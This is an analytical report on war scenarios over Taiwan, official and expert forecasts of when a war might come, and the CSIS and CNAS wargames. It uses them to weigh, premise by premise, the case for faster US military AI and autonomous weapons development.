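# War scenarios in East Asia and the case for military AI competition with China

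## The war over Taiwan and the argument for military AI

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.3 million people off the coast of mainland China. China claims the island and reserves the right to take it by force, and the United States might fight to stop that. Nobody has fought such a war, so governments, armed forces and research institutes study it through scenarios, which describe how a war could unfold under stated assumptions but don't predict that one will happen. Some scenarios are written stories, and others come from wargames, in which people play the sides in a conflict and rules or umpires decide what their moves achieve. American officials and analysts use both kinds to argue that the United States should build up its military artificial intelligence faster, while their critics often draw the opposite conclusion from the same scenarios.

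### Taiwan's status and the American commitment

Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945. The Republic of China, which then governed the mainland, took over the island, lost a civil war to the Communist Party and retreated there in 1949, according to Susan Lawrence's *Taiwan* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. Taiwan has elected its presidents directly since 1996. The People's Republic, which the Communists founded on the mainland, has never controlled Taiwan. Xi Jinping, China's leader, says China will try to unify with Taiwan peacefully, but he refuses to rule out force.

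The United States recognised the government in Taipei until 1979, then switched recognition to Beijing and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress replaced the treaty with the Taiwan Relations Act. Under the act, the United States sells Taiwan arms and maintains its own capacity to resist an attack on the island, but the act leaves open whether it would use that capacity, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. Supporters of the policy think it restrains both Beijing and Taipei and gives Taiwan a reason to pay for its own defence. In the Brookings Institution's *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* (2026), Matthew Turpin objects that the policy took shape when China posed no serious military threat to the island.

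President Trump has made it harder to tell whether the United States would defend Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service notes that while in Beijing to meet Xi in May 2026, he told Fox News that he did not want Taiwan to "go independent" and leave Americans to fight a war 9,500 miles away. He also held back a $14 billion arms package, which he described as a good negotiating chip. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress the next month that policy had not changed. Any scenario in which American forces fight from the first day therefore depends on a political decision that no law requires.

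### What China could do

The Taiwan Strait is about 70 nautical miles (130 km) wide at its narrowest and 220 (about 410 km) at its widest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan Defense and Military Issues* (2025). Weather makes the strait dangerous for part of the year, and Taiwan's mountains and crowded west coast make a landing difficult. Caitlin Campbell writes in the paper's June 2026 edition that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has spent decades modernising mainly to overcome these obstacles and annex the island.

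China already routinely coerces Taiwan through near-daily patrols, large exercises, cyber operations and disinformation, which analysts call "gray zone" tactics. China Coast Guard ships entered restricted waters around the Taiwanese islands of Kinmen and Matsu an average of 13 times a week in 2024, up from 8 the year before, according to the Pentagon's annual China report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (Department of War, 2025). Campbell notes that many observers think China's leaders would rather gain control slowly by such means than risk a war between two nuclear powers.

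A quarantine would go further without a shot being fired. In *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* (2025), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Eric Rosenbach, Ethan Lee and Bethany Russell describe one in which Beijing announces "enhanced customs inspections" and its coast guard boards merchant ships near Taipei, Taichung and Kaohsiung. Beijing can stop every ship or only those that might carry weapons, and it can ease the pressure at any time.

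In a blockade, the PLA itself would cut off Taiwan's imports by sea and air for weeks or months, while firing missiles and perhaps seizing outlying islands. The Pentagon's account does not assess what would make a blockade succeed or fail, according to the Taipei Times (2025). China could also take an outlying island as a separate operation. Kinmen lies less than four kilometres from the mainland, and the Belfer Center's analysis predicts that it would fall to a large enough assault, but leaves open how much effort that would take.

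The next option is open bombardment, for which China has about a thousand short-range missiles that can reach Taiwan in eight minutes. The last is invasion. In the Pentagon's version, as summarised by the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, the PLA would have to win control of the air and sea, break through the coastal defences, and establish and supply a beachhead. After that it would face mountains and cities. Campbell ranks invasion as the riskiest campaign. One option could also lead to another. For example, a failed blockade could become an invasion with little warning, because the warships would already be in place.

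The Pentagon judges its forces by how well they could defend Taiwan. Korea gets less attention in arguments about AI competition with China because a war there would most likely begin with North Korea, on land, and China's role is uncertain. The disputes in the East and South China Seas are over small islands and reefs, and have mostly involved coast guards and militias. In June 2024, for example, Chinese militiamen hacked at Philippine boats with axes and spears.

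### Four kinds of military AI

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as navigating or striking a target, without a human controlling it at that moment. Some weapons already had a degree of autonomy in the Second World War, when homing torpedoes tracked ships. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by whether a person selects the target. Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Switchblade drones that Ukraine has fired at Russian forces are probably semi-autonomous, since an operator programs the target beforehand.

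Target-finding and intelligence software picks out ships, radars and missile launchers from satellite pictures, sonar recordings and radio signals. Developers typically train it on thousands of labelled images of the enemy's equipment and have specialists correct its mistakes. The software can guide a crewed bomber as easily as a drone. Decision-support software pulls reports together, proposes plans or ranks targets for commanders, but leaves the decision to a person. The danger with decision support is that a hurried officer will accept bad advice.

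The remaining kind is cyber operations. AI can help attackers find flaws in an opponent's networks and help defenders repair their own. The threat does not depend on AI. The Pentagon reports that by 2024, Chinese espionage campaigns such as Volt Typhoon had penetrated American critical infrastructure.

Taiwan scenarios are relevant mostly to autonomous weapons and, less directly, to the software that finds their targets. People often argue about "military AI" as if it were one thing, but a wargame in which drones sink landing ships is no reason to buy an AI planning aid or a better hacking tool.

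### The argument in five premises

The case for competing harder with China in military AI runs like this:

1. War over Taiwan is likely enough, and soon enough, to plan for.
2. Present US and allied forces would lose that war, or pay too much to win it.
3. AI-enabled systems would change that.
4. China is building such systems and would gain if the United States held back.
5. Building them faster makes war less likely, not more.

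If a war over Taiwan is remote, the money for military AI has better uses and there is no reason to hurry. The evidence on this comes from intelligence estimates, expert forecasts and China's visible preparations. If present forces would already win with acceptable losses, there is no gap for AI to fill. The evidence on that has to come from wargames and campaign models, because nobody has fought such a war.

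The third premise is about the difference the AI systems would make, so a wargame that ends badly for the United States cannot establish it. An analyst has to play the war with and without the systems, calculate how many targets they would hit, or look at how comparable weapons have performed in Ukraine and Iran. Without this premise, heavy losses in a wargame are as good a reason to buy missiles, mines or concrete shelters as to buy AI systems.

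The argument for competition depends on the premise that China would pull ahead in military AI if the United States held back. Without it, the other premises would support only buying a fixed number of drones for the strait. If China would hold back too, an agreement might be cheaper than competing. Chinese military writing and purchasing records can show what the PLA is building, but they give only indirect evidence of whether it would gain from American restraint, because that restraint has not happened.

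The last premise relies on deterrence by denial, which means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail, rather than by threatening punishment afterwards. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, said the aim was to make China's leaders conclude every day that "today is not the day". The counterargument is the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive measures make the other feel less safe, so it arms too. Historical arms races, formal models and crisis experiments offer evidence on which effect is stronger.

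One could defend a build-up without the fifth premise, as insurance against a war that may come anyway, but only if it reduced expected losses. In a hypothetical case where the build-up raised the chance of war from 10 to 15 per cent, it would have to cut the losses in that war by more than a third. The full argument needs all five premises, and someone who is 80 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33 per cent sure of them all.

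### The premises in one report

Rosenbach, Lee and Russell wrote their report about Replicator, the Pentagon programme that Hicks announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly. They conclude that fully autonomous weapons are "necessary" to support an American defence of Taiwan. They are unusually candid, and their report contains much of the best material against their conclusion.

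They explicitly assume the first premise. Their main assumption is that the PLA wants to be able to invade by 2027, a belief they attribute to US officials. They add that a blockade or invasion is more likely after that year, and that they use the date because it underscores the "pressing need" for Replicator. They don't estimate the probability of war. They also assume that American intelligence would give enough warning and would reveal whether a blockade or an invasion was coming.

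They do have evidence for the second premise, which they take from other sources. Citing war games by two Washington institutes, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Center for a New American Security, they write that the United States could lose dozens of ships and run out of long-range munitions within a week. In support, they say that one long-range anti-ship missile takes two years to make, costs $3 million and fits only two types of American aircraft.

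For the third premise, the Belfer Center paper argues that the PLA would open an invasion by jamming radio links and satellite navigation, that remotely piloted drones need those links, and that only weapons that can work without them would therefore keep fighting. This is a decent argument that a drone fleet would need autonomy, but it doesn't show that an autonomous fleet would save Taiwan. The paper assumes that it would, and presents no game or calculation that compares the war with and without one. It even describes such weapons as "unlikely in the near term to alter the U.S.-China military balance", partly because Chinese jammers, guns and microwave weapons would destroy or disable many of them.

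The timing is also awkward. A February 2025 estimate put fully autonomous weapons fit for Taiwan's defence at least five years away, in 2030 or later, well after the year that makes the need look pressing. AI software has improved quickly since then, so five years may be too long. But the estimate also reflected battery limits, scarce training data and the work of testing. The 20-kilogram battery-powered drone given as an example flies 25 km, less than a fifth of the strait's narrowest width. Fixed-wing aircraft and boats go much further, so the short range rules out that design but not the wider plan.

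A deeper problem is the tension between the first premise and the third. Rosenbach, Lee and Russell call a blockade China's most likely strategy, but they doubt that a president would use fully autonomous weapons against one. Breaking a blockade requires surveillance, escorting merchant ships and deciding, minute by minute, whether someone has crossed a red line, and leaders would want people to make that decision. Semi-autonomous systems could still gather intelligence or lay smart mines, but the weapons they call necessary are for an invasion, which they consider less likely. An advocate could reply that an invasion would be so much worse than a blockade that it is worth preparing for even if it is unlikely. That is a fair reply, but it requires an estimate of how likely an invasion is, which Rosenbach, Lee and Russell do not give.

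They give evidence for half of the fourth premise. They document China's industrial capacity, commercial drone makers and lower costs, and they point to Chinese drones and a microwave weapon on public display. They assume the other half, that China would gain if the United States held back. Yet they worry about nearly the opposite, that a race in autonomous weapons "could ultimately favor Beijing" because China can build more of them.

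On the fifth, they argue that Replicator strengthens deterrence but also that it "will fuel the U.S.-China security dilemma", perhaps enough to start the war it is meant to prevent. To address this, they recommend fielding the weapons "rapidly and responsibly". The report does not measure one effect against the other, so the claim that war becomes less likely on balance is also an assumption.

### Four responses

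Advocates of building faster follow Hicks, who set out to field thousands of autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months to overcome China's advantage in ships, missiles and people (The Japan Times, 2023). Others want to build differently, including analysts at the Center for a New American Security, who propose in War on the Rocks a "Hellscape" of tens of thousands of cheap uncrewed systems to stop an invasion on Taiwan's beaches. Jennifer Kavanagh, in the Brookings Institution's *A strategy for staying out* (2026), would not plan to fight at all. She accepts that China might take the island, and argues that the United States could live with that more easily than with a war that might kill tens or hundreds of thousands on each side. Supporters of agreed limits can point to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding principles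 that 54 states had endorsed by March 2024.

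## Official estimates and expert forecasts of when war might come

The first premise is that a war over Taiwan is likely enough and soon enough to plan for, and the date usually given is 2027. Officials and commentators have made three different claims about that year: that Xi Jinping ordered the PLA to be ready by then, that the PLA will be able to win by then, and that China intends to attack by then. Only the last is about when war will come, and it has the least evidence.

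### Where 2027 came from

On 9 March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee. Senator Dan Sullivan listed alarming Chinese actions from the past year, including the crushing of dissent in Hong Kong and a border conflict with India, and asked how they affected Davidson's timeline for a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. Davidson answered that Taiwan was clearly one of China's ambitions and that "the threat is manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years", which meant by March 2027. He cited China's new ships, aircraft and rockets but mentioned no order or plan and gave no probability. His answer is also untestable, because a threat can be "manifest" without an attack.

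Earlier in the same exchange, Sullivan had asked whether Davidson needed all of a $4.6 billion fund for deterrence in the Pacific, and Davidson said he did. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that Beijing accused him the next day of trying to "hype up" the threat to inflate American defence spending. The timing is weak evidence of his motive, because a commander who sincerely believed in the threat would have asked for the money too.

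The PLA did have its own goal for 2027, the year of its centenary. According to the Pentagon, China's military leadership adopted the goal internally in late 2019, and the Communist Party announced it in October 2020. The public version is to speed up "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", the last being the PLA's word for bringing AI into its forces. It does not mention Taiwan, and further goals follow for 2035 and 2049.

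William Burns, then director of the CIA, said at Georgetown University in February 2023 that the agency knew "as a matter of intelligence" that Xi had told the PLA to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan successfully. He immediately added, in remarks the CIA published as *Trainor Award Ceremony IHO William J. Burns* (2023), that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 "or any other year". In a television interview later that month, reported in DW's *China has doubts on ability to invade Taiwan, CIA chief says* (2023), Burns said that Xi and his generals doubted an invasion would succeed.

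Later accounts tend to omit the officials' qualifications. In March 2026, The Washington Times (2026) wrote that Davidson had disclosed an order to the PLA and that Burns had said in 2023 that an assault was a matter of when, not if. Davidson disclosed no such order in his answer to Sullivan, and Burns said something close to the opposite at Georgetown.

### What the PLA is able to do

The strongest official statement on ability is in the Pentagon's December 2025 China report, which says that by the end of 2027 Beijing expects its forces to be capable of winning a war over Taiwan. This paraphrases the PLA's goal of being capable of "strategic decisive victory" by that year, which the Pentagon thinks "likely" means winning with acceptable losses, probably in a war that the United States has joined. Its analysts concede that China hides the details. They also note that Chinese media linked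 the 2027 goals to countering American forces in the region and bringing Taiwan's leaders to the negotiating table on Beijing's terms, which might not require a landing.

The same report also contains evidence pointing the other way. The Pentagon judged that, as of 2024, China's leaders were probably still "unsure" that the PLA could seize Taiwan while holding off the United States. It judged that China "almost certainly" lacked the ships and aircraft to carry a large landing force across the strait, and it saw no sign that China was building many more landing ships. China was training with civilian ferries, perhaps to fill the gap. The shortage of landing ships is useful evidence because they take years to build and are hard to hide, but it matters less for a blockade or a bombardment, which need far fewer of them.

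Xi has also been removing commanders. Only 15 of the 42 military members of the party's Central Committee attended its main meeting in October 2025, according to *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In *Latest Pentagon Report*, Erickson (2026) interprets the Pentagon's message as "simultaneous disruption and progress" towards a fixed deadline. That seems about right. The order is real as far as outsiders can tell, but it is unclear whether the PLA will meet it.

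### The 2026 intelligence assessment

The main public source on China's intentions is the *Annual Threat Assessment*, in which the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) reports to Congress on dangers mainly over the coming year. The agencies judged in March 2026 that China's leaders "do not currently plan" to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no "fixed timeline" for unification. They expected Beijing to spend 2026 trying to create the conditions for unification short of conflict. China publicly insists on unification as part of its "national rejuvenation" by 2049, but the agencies thought a decision to use force would depend on the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's politics and whether the United States would intervene.

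The agencies wrote that Chinese officials recognise a landing would be "extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure", especially if the United States intervened. This gives some support to the case for a build-up, since deterrence by denial only works on leaders who worry about failing. But if Beijing already sees a high risk of failure, present forces are providing some deterrence, which is hard to reconcile with the second premise, that those forces would lose.

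In *U.S. Intelligence*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Liang (2026) notes that the assessment contradicts a "widespread interpretation" of what Burns said in 2023. The assessment is compatible with what he actually said. It is also compatible with the Pentagon report, because an army can prepare to win a war by 2027 without its government planning to start one.

The agencies cover AI in a separate chapter. They call China the most capable competitor to the United States in AI and say it aims to take over as global leader by 2030. They add that AI has already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent wars, and that humans must keep control of the machines. The AI chapter and the pages on Taiwan never mention each other's subject, so anyone who cites the assessment as a reason to build military AI for a Taiwan war is making that connection themselves.

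### Objections to the assessment

The Washington Times collected complaints from several former officials, and the complaints vary a lot in quality. Jim Fanell, a former intelligence chief of the US Pacific Fleet, called it "blatantly wrong" to say that China has no plan to take Taiwan. He argued that Xi and his predecessor, Hu Jintao, had both ordered the PLA to be able to do so by 2020. But ordering the PLA to be able to take Taiwan is different from planning to attack, and the 2020 deadline he cites passed without a war.

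Randy Schriver, who worked on China at the State Department and the Pentagon, said that any estimate of China's intentions is subject to "the whims of a single, very isolated leader", who might decide tomorrow that the war with Iran had left the United States distracted and short of munitions, and attack. Carl Schuster, a retired navy captain, agreed that China has no set date "on the surface", but feared that the assessment would lead readers to relax. He compared it to American analysts' belief, held until 1941, that Japan was averse to risk.

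Schriver and Schuster dispute what follows from the finding. Intentions can change overnight, while a fleet takes years to build, so a defence planner who waits for the intention will be too late. Burns went to Moscow in November 2021, about three months before the invasion of Ukraine, to tell Vladimir Putin what the United States knew of his plans. American intelligence can therefore sometimes detect a decision to go to war, but with enough warning to move forces rather than to develop and manufacture a new weapon. This is a decent argument for preparing despite the assessment, but it doesn't establish how much preparation is needed, and taken alone it would justify arming against anything a capable rival might one day do.

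Other critics questioned the agencies' motives. The newspaper reported that the official who drafted the Taiwan section had donated to Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. John Tkacik, a former State Department analyst, said the authors might have been trying not to offend Beijing before President Trump's visit. He complained that they had ignored the PLA's daily flights and patrols near Taiwan, but suspected they were "right in [their] broad conclusion". A senior intelligence official replied that the assessment reflected the agencies' collective judgement and matched their other work, and dismissed Burns's remarks as "old". That dismissal is weak, because Xi's order doesn't expire with age and the assessment doesn't deny that he gave it.

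Montgomery and Yang (2026) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington institute, objected in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* that the agencies had hedged on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis. They have a case, because the headline finding rules out only a planned invasion in one year, and the Taiwan pages don't estimate the chance of a blockade or a quarantine, which many analysts consider more likely than an invasion.

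Miles Yu, a former State Department official who also thought the assessment played down the threat, opposed guessing dates at all and called them "mirages that distract from the real levers of deterrence". He argued that Beijing's choice would depend on more than its intent and capabilities. It would also depend on what China stood to lose and whether it had an opportunity, and China controls neither. If he is right, the 2027 date was a poor argument for a build-up even before the agencies softened it.

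Official views have since moved further from 2027. In October 2026 The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reported that US officials thought an invasion before 2028 unlikely because the PLA's preparations had slipped, partly due to the anti-corruption purges, and Beijing was waiting for Taiwan's 2028 election. They thought China might consider force more seriously after that if the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, won again. According to Reuters, Trump says Xi told him China would not attack while Trump is president, but Beijing has never confirmed this.

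Later that month General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, said that 2027 was still relevant to his command. He had been Davidson's chief of staff in 2021 and had helped prepare the testimony. The date entered the debate as a warning about China, but the US Army now treats it mainly as a target. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026), an article by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, explains that Clark meant a deadline for American preparedness, not a forecast of war.

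### What specialists expect

Surveys of China experts are a limited substitute for secret official estimates, because many respondents are former officials and most of the questions are not about how likely a war is.

Lin, Hart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts for CSIS in late 2023. 80 per cent of the Americans and 60 per cent of the Taiwanese agreed that China was then capable of blockading Taiwan, but only 27 and 17 per cent agreed that it was capable of invading. Only 13 per cent of the Americans and 6 per cent of the Taiwanese thought the 2027 modernisation deadline would affect Beijing's choice between a quarantine, a blockade and an invasion.

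The survey also asked experts to assume that Beijing's goal was to force unification immediately. Under that assumption, 77 per cent of the Taiwanese experts and a slightly smaller share of the Americans called an invasion likely or very likely in the next five years. When the assumed goal was only to punish or coerce Taiwan, the vast majority did not think an invasion likely. Neither answer measures how likely Beijing is to adopt the more extreme goal. If there were a 5 per cent chance that it would do so within five years, and a 75 per cent chance that it would then invade, the chance of an invasion would be 0.05 × 0.75, or just under 4 per cent. Quoting the 77 per cent alone omits the assumption and mistakes a share of respondents for a probability. People also tend to overestimate the likelihood of detailed scenarios, which makes this mistake easier.

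In December 2025, 79 American experts answered the later CSIS survey. Some 41 per cent thought the risk of a US-China military conflict over Taiwan in the next three years was higher than it had been a year earlier, 24 per cent thought it was lower, and 35 per cent saw no change. The survey did not measure how large they thought the risk was, so an expert who thought it had risen from 1 to 2 per cent would give the same answer as one who thought it had risen from 20 to 40 per cent. The experts also gave less weight to the purges than US officials would ten months later. Only 13 per cent thought the purges had damaged readiness enough to stop China from using significant force in the next two years, while about 57 per cent saw a major impact that would not stop it.

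In early 2025, Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, asked experts more directly for its *Expert Survey* how likely China was to invade Taiwan within five years. It contacted 162 experts and 51 replied, so the sample may lean towards people with strong views. The possible answers ran from "very likely" to "very unlikely", with no numbers attached. One expert could mean 10 per cent by "somewhat unlikely" and another 40 per cent, which is a very large difference when setting a defence budget.

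Public forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let people without expertise give a numerical probability that an event will happen by a stated date. Participants can revise their forecasts as news comes in. The platform combines the forecasts and scores them once the date has passed.

### How to score a forecast of a war that has not happened

The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives a 2 per cent chance of invasion each year and another gives 5 per cent, they score 0.0004 and 0.0025 for a year without an invasion. Both scores are very good, but a forecaster who said an invasion was impossible would do better, with a score of 0.

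Watching for more years doesn't help much to show which forecaster is right. Five quiet years have a probability of about 90 per cent if the first is right and 77 per cent if the second is. After five such years, someone who had trusted the two equally should be only about 54 per cent confident in the first. It would take nearly a century of peace to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. By then the governments, the weapons and probably the dispute would be different, so the peace would no longer be a test of the original forecasts.

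Readers can check a forecaster's record on other questions. If a forecaster gave each of 100 events a 5 per cent chance, about five should have happened. Readers can also check predictions of steps short of war. In the 2023 CSIS survey, most of the American experts worried that if Beijing disliked the result of Taiwan's January 2024 election, it might hold a large exercise encircling the island that year, but few expected a quarantine, a blockade or an invasion. Nearly half of the Taiwanese experts expected nothing worse than non-military coercion. Beijing did dislike the result, and the PLA then held two large exercises that simulated a blockade. During the second, China's coast guard circled Taiwan for the first time.

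The Americans were closer and deserve some credit. But China had held big exercises around Taiwan in both of the previous two years, so this forecast concerned a fairly regular event. Skill at predicting exercises may not carry over to predicting an invasion, which would depend on a single decision by a few people under conditions that have never arisen.

### From a probability to a budget

Small annual chances of war add up. If the chance is 2 per cent a year, the chance of five years without war is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 0.90, which leaves about a 10 per cent chance of war in that time. At 5 per cent a year, it is about 23 per cent. This assumes the risk is the same every year, which the officials quoted in October 2026 would dispute. If the risk were 1 per cent in each of the first two years and 4 per cent in each of the next three, the total would be about 13 per cent, most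 of it in the last three years.

A 10 per cent chance of war can justify a lot of spending if the war would be bad enough. Suppose it would cost the United States $5 trillion, counting lives, ships and lost trade. A programme that cut the five-year chance of war from 10 to 9 per cent would then be worth up to $50 billion, even though the most likely outcome is no war either way. The first premise can therefore justify preparation without a predicted date, even though nobody has shown that war is imminent or even probable.

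But this calculation applies to anything that lowers the risk by one percentage point, whether a drone fleet, a larger stock of missiles or a diplomatic understanding with Beijing. A higher chance of war raises the value of them all. Choosing between them requires knowing how much each would reduce the risk or the damage, and no forecast of when war will come includes that.

The timing of the danger affects which weapons are worth buying, though not in the way that advocates of military AI usually suggest. If the danger peaked in 2027, the best purchases would be weapons that factories can already deliver, such as existing missiles and mines, rather than fully autonomous weapons that may not be ready before 2030. A later or more spread-out risk leaves time to develop autonomous weapons, so the softer official estimates of 2026 arguably strengthen the case for developing them while removing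 the reason to hurry. Spending on them kept growing after the estimates softened, which suggests that the date was never the only reason for it.

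## Wargames of an invasion and a blockade of Taiwan

The second premise is that present US and allied forces would lose a war over Taiwan, or win it only with unacceptable losses. The main public evidence is a few wargames played in Washington. Advocates of autonomous weapons, including researchers at the Belfer Center, cite the US losses of ships and missiles in these games. In the most thorough of the games, though, China usually fails to take the island.

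### How the CSIS invasion game works

*The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, describes a wargame of a Chinese landing on Taiwan in 2026, which they ran 24 times for CSIS. They wanted to know whether the landing would succeed, what losses it would cause and which assumptions mattered most. Each game begins after China has decided to invade, so the results don't show how likely an invasion is.

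The players use two maps. One covers the Western Pacific in hexagons about 600 km across, with counters for squadrons of 24 fighters or 12 bombers, groups of warships and groups of four submarines. The other covers Taiwan in 30 km hexagons and is used for ground combat. Each turn represents 3.5 days, so players can get through about three weeks of war in a day of play, but they give orders for half a week at a time and cannot react on the second day to what went wrong on the first. Every run opens with the same Chinese bombardment, which the designers worked out beforehand. It destroys most of Taiwan's navy and air force.

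Written rules decide nearly all the fighting, so that the umpires' opinions matter as little as possible. Cancian and colleagues based some rules on history, such as using the record of Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate how many troops China could land. They based others on weapons data, such as the number of missiles needed to cover an airfield. Most rules combine the two.

The rule for anti-ship missiles shows how much such choices can matter. The designers assumed that 15 per cent of missiles would malfunction, as in the 1991 Gulf War, and then gave the target ships several chances to stop the rest. On average, about 6 per cent of subsonic missiles and 7 per cent of supersonic ones hit. In past attacks on ships that were alert and defended themselves, 34 of 124 missiles (27 per cent) hit. Because of this gap, the team also played some runs with a 25 per cent hit rate, which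 hurt China more because it has far more ships within range.

In the base case, every assumption takes its most likely value. Taiwan resists and the United States joins at once. Japan lets American aircraft fight from bases in Japan and enters the war if China attacks it. The excursions change one or more of these assumptions. Trying every combination would have taken more than 33.5 million games, so the team varied the assumptions that were most uncertain or most likely to change the result.

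### What happened in the 24 runs

The team played the base case three times. In two runs the invaders captured no major city and ran out of supplies within ten days. In the third they took the port of Tainan, but American air strikes stopped them from using it, and the team scored the run as a stalemate moving against China. In all three, missiles and submarines destroyed at least 90 per cent of the Chinese landing fleet. On average, about 30,000 Chinese troops were left holding 7 per cent of the island, supplied only by air.

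The pessimistic runs all assumed that the JASSM-ER, a long-range American missile designed for targets on land, could not hit ships at sea. Most also assumed at least three other problems, such as a late American entry or a slow Taiwanese reaction. Cancian and colleagues count 18 of these runs in one place and 19 in another, but list outcomes for only 15. Three were clear Chinese defeats and twelve were stalemates, of which seven were moving against China, three were moving towards China and two could have gone either way. China never took Taipei or more than a quarter of the island. But how the stalemates would have ended is uncertain, because play stopped after two to five weeks and the campaigns might have lasted months.

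Average losses were as follows. The figures vary slightly from chapter to chapter.

| Runs | Outcome | United States | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case (3) | Two Chinese defeats, one stalemate moving against China | 270 aircraft, 17 ships | 112 aircraft, 26 ships | 155 aircraft, 138 ships |
| Pessimistic (18 or 19) | Mostly stalemates, no clear Chinese victory | 484 aircraft, 14 ships | 161 aircraft, 14 ships | 327 aircraft, 113 ships |
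| Optimistic (2) | Two quick Chinese defeats | 200 aircraft, 8 ships | 90 aircraft, 16 ships | 18 aircraft, 129 ships |
| Taiwan alone (1) | Chinese victory | None | None | 240 aircraft, 34 ships |

When Taiwan fought alone, Chinese tanks reached the presidential palace in Taipei after ten weeks, and China suffered about 70,000 casualties on land. The other Chinese victory came in a scenario called "Ragnarok". The team designed it by asking what China would need to beat both a determined Taiwan and the United States, and concluded that it would need a neutral Japan and some way of neutralising American bombers. The United States lost four aircraft carriers, 43 cruisers and destroyers and 15 submarines in that scenario.

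The two assumptions that helped China most were therefore about political decisions that better weapons would do little to change: that the United States stays out of the war, and that Japan refuses to let U.S. forces use its bases.

The United States suffered heavy losses even when it won. Of the American and allied aircraft lost, Chinese missiles destroyed about 90 per cent on the ground, at crowded airfields with few shelters. The United States also lost two carriers in each base-case run, partly because the scenario places them near Okinawa beforehand as a show of force. Cancian and colleagues estimate that the United States would suffer about half as many casualties in three weeks as it did in 20 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan.

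These results give little support to the claim that the United States would lose, at least if it fights. Whether its losses would be too great depends on what Taiwan's freedom is worth to Americans, and the team explicitly takes no position on that.

### What the team would buy

Cancian and colleagues list four conditions for defeating an invasion. Taiwan's army must hold the line. The United States must join the fighting within days, because China can cut the island off and prevent the kind of resupply Ukraine receives overland. American aircraft must be able to fight from Japan. The United States must also have enough long-range anti-ship missiles for its aircraft to attack from beyond the reach of China's air defences.

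In every base-case run, the United States used up its whole stock of about 450 Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs) within a week. That stock is only enough to load a squadron of 12 bombers about twice, at about 200 missiles per load. The United States has thousands of JASSM-ER missiles, which would make up for the shortage if they can hit moving ships, but the team could not establish from public sources whether they can. Their top priority is therefore to buy more LRASMs. Both missiles come off the same production line, and the Pentagon's 2023 budget plan was for 581 JASSMs and 88 LRASMs, which Cancian and colleagues call "backward".

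They also recommend more submarines, cheaper fighters, smaller warships and keeping old bombers in service. Hardened shelters are a particularly good buy, since 400 of them at about $6 million each would cost $2.4 billion, less than one new attack submarine.

AI and autonomy play almost no part in the game. The designers included only capabilities that a country had demonstrated or had concrete plans to field, and they generally turned down players' ideas for new systems. None of the excursions changed how much AI either side had. Cyberattacks have modest effects. For example, the United States can cut power to some Chinese ports, which reduces the number of troops China can land by 20 per cent for one turn. Uncrewed craft appear mainly in the recommendations, as decoys that draw missiles away from carriers and underwater vehicles that lay mines.

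This rule kept wishful thinking out of the game, but it also means the results are not evidence for or against the third premise, that AI-enabled systems would change the outcome. More anti-ship missiles made the defence much easier. Nobody tried a drone fleet in their place, though the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) has since run an exercise with drones.

### What a losing side might do

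The CSIS invasion game left out nuclear weapons, but an earlier CNAS game included them. CNAS ran that game, set in 2027, with the NBC programme Meet the Press and published it as *Dangerous Straits* (2022). According to CNAS, six people, including two members of Congress, played American defence officials, and six played China's Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Umpires judged the results. Neither side won control of the air, and Becca Wasser, who helped lead the game, told CNAS that no one felt they had won or lost by the end. Cancian and colleagues note that the game ended with the use of nuclear weapons.

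In 2024 the CSIS team, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added nuclear weapons to its game, moved its setting to 2028 and ran it 15 times. *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* describes the results. A total of 85 participants acted as military commanders and could recommend nuclear use or a settlement.

Players used nuclear weapons in eight of the 15 games. In seven, a China team struck first because its invasion was failing, typically with 12 to 30 weapons. In the eighth, an American team struck first because it wrongly believed it was losing. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, five in a phased Chinese withdrawal, five in a ceasefire that left China holding part of Taiwan, and one in a return to the prewar situation. One had no clear ending.

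This is a problem for deterrence by denial, because the danger came from the defence succeeding. A fleet of missiles or drones that sinks the landing force may force a Chinese leader to choose between defeat and using nuclear weapons. On the other hand, players in the optimistic runs of the invasion game thought a very quick Chinese defeat was the least likely to escalate, since China would have few troops ashore to rescue. If they are right, a defence that can win only slowly may be more dangerous than one that wins at once. Nobody has tested this properly. Cancian and colleagues conclude that the United States should prepare terms that let China stop fighting without humiliation.

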